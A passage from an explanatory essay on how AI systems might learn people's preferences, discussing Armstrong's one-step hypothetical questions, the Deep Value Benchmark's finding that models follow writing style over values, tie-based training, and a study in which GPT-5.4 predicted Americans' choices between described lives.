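Changing the choice would help the learner tell whether Anna enjoys the visits or dreads them. If she could make the long visit on Tuesday, it would have a weight of 1/2 and be worth 6 if she enjoys the visits and −14 if she dreads them. She would then choose the long visit if she enjoys them and the hour on Monday if she dreads them. This works only if the learner assumes that a long visit is worth as much to her on Tuesday as on Thursday. Economists use similar variation to estimate how strongly people favour the present. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions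 in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) relies on circumstances that affect later rewards but not present ones, and assumes that people foresee their own bias. The gym members who overestimated their future visits seem not to have fully foreseen theirs.

### Questions that nobody asks

A learning algorithm can't observe Anna choosing between her life and ten others. Someone could ask her, but her first answer may set a precedent for her later ones, as happened when students put a price on an unpleasant noise. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes estimating what people would think if someone asked them, without actually asking.

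Armstrong starts by observing that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone busy explaining an idea isn't thinking about their safety or their taste in music, but a question would bring either to mind at once. He therefore imagines all the brief events that might make a person consider something during, say, a week, such as a friend's question or something on television in the background. The person need not say anything, as long as they judge one state of affairs better than another. Each event has to be short and the first of its kind that week, so that it changes the person as little as possible.

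A one-step hypothetical is a question of this kind about something the person has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong wants to know what people would think when they first consider the problem, which is a more modest aim than finding out what they would think if they were wiser. Anna's question about the strangers would qualify if she had never thought about it before. No one could ask a real person all these questions, so an AI system would have to estimate the answers.

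A reader called Avturchin asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice that they then stick to for consistency. He said he might answer the question about Neanderthals at random and later find reasons why his answer was right. Armstrong replied that it was "a bit of both". He expects the answers to vary with wording and timing and to contradict each other more often than answers to familiar questions, but not to be random. He thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. He considers the worry about later rationalising irrelevant, because nobody would actually ask the questions.

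That answers the second half of the objection but not the first. If Anna has no view about the ten strangers, an accurate estimate of her answer only predicts something she would make up. The estimates could still help show that she has no view. If a system predicts that Anna would say yes to 95 out of 100 fair wordings of the question, the wording hardly affects her answer. If it predicts 55, her answer depends heavily on the wording, and someone has to decide which wordings count. Armstrong leaves how to handle contradictions as a separate problem.

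The estimates also need checking. Researchers could ask people a random selection of the questions and compare their answers with the system's predictions, but this would only test whether the system predicts answers. A system could do very well on this test by learning that most people like to sound generous.

### Following the value or the style

A learner may also predict someone's choices from a feature that merely accompanies what they care about. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments. By coincidence, all these doctors are in family medicine. A healthcare assistant could learn to recommend either doctors who explain things well or family doctors.

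*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) creates this ambiguity on purpose. It shows language models a series of choices in which a user always prefers, for example, an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. It then swaps the writing styles and has the models predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes informally or one that is fair and writes formally.

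Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and none reached 50%. Seeing 40 examples instead of 5 made no real difference. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the style. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%.

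The extra examples couldn't show whether the value or the style explained the user's choices, because both predicted every choice equally well. The benchmark therefore measures which explanation a model uses when the evidence supports both. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, since people don't always act on their values and style is easier to see. In one check, people predicted the choice that fitted the value 91% of the time, but they had been told what the user valued. The models also did well when told which values the options expressed, so much of their difficulty seems to be recognising the value from the examples.

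The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are far more capable, so the 30% may be out of date. A better model could make more sensible guesses about what people tend to care about, but the examples would be just as ambiguous, so it would still be guessing about this user.

Choosing the examples differently would help more. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) discusses recent theory showing that models can keep relying on irrelevant features even with unlimited data about people's preferences, because of how the features occur together in the data. It proposes adding ties, which are pairs of replies that are equally good but differ in an irrelevant feature such as length. If a model learns that a formal and an informal version of the same reply are equally good, it has less reason to attribute people's preferences to formality. Someone still has to decide that the two replies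 are equally good, so they must already know which features matter. That is fairly easy for length, but it would be harder to write two answers for Anna that express equal concern for strangers and differ only in how noble they sound.

A learner could also state its explanation and let the person correct it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) notes that two options may differ in thousands of ways, so a choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. It finds that language models reliably give reasonable explanations when asked to explain a choice in writing. An assistant might tell the patient, "You seem to prefer family doctors," and she could reply that she just wants someone who explains things. This would probably work well for doctors. It is riskier for moral questions, because people will sometimes accept and defend a view they never expressed, as they did when discussing survey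 answers that had been secretly reversed.

### Choosing between whole lives

The most impressive recent results come from a model that was given no examples of anyone's choices. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave Americans pairs of short biographies and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each biography described someone's work, family, friendships and death. The researchers randomly varied income and age at death, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. They then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The main analysis covered almost 30,000 choices by about 2,900 people.

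Two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. So to predict which life a random American would choose, it is better to ask the model than another American. The survey results were not public when the model answered, so it can't have been repeating them.

Part of the explanation is that people answer inconsistently. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time, and that on average 80% of people truly prefer the same one of the two lives. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning, but both figures are uncertain by more than 20 points either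 way.

Because income, length of life and hardship varied independently, the researchers could also work out how much income people would give up for a longer life or less hardship. Models in the Deep Value Benchmark do not see features separated in this way until the test. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the values its choices implied for longevity and hardship were within 50% of people's. When it reasoned first, they were between 50% and 150% away, and the difference for longevity was too large to be chance. Reasoning therefore made the model slightly better at predicting answers but worse at estimating what the features of a life were worth. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention to whatever stands out in a story, which helps it pick the more popular life but not weigh years against dollars.

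These results concern people on average. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, sex and family situation, and in another test added their answers to eight questions about attitudes, including risk and altruism. Neither meaningfully improved its predictions. In a typical pair, a model that always chose the life most people prefer would match the true preferences of 80% of people, but could not identify the other 20%. In the invented population, where one person in five puts ten strangers' lives first, knowing the majority's view would give an interviewer no new information about whether Anna is an exception.

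The human answers were hypothetical too, since nobody who chose a short, rich life had to live it. If people overstate how much they care about community because it sounds admirable, a model trained on millions of pages written by such people will give the same misleading answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet be certain whether the model recovers people's preferences or reproduces their biases. It doesn't copy every bias, though. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

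They suggest testing models in settings where researchers already understand how people's answers are biased. An experiment like the one in Cambridge, where people who faced the choice kept far more money than people who imagined it, would suit this well. A model that had only learned how people answer hypothetical questions would predict the smaller amount even for the real choice. The experiment would have to be new, because the model's training data may describe the Cambridge one.
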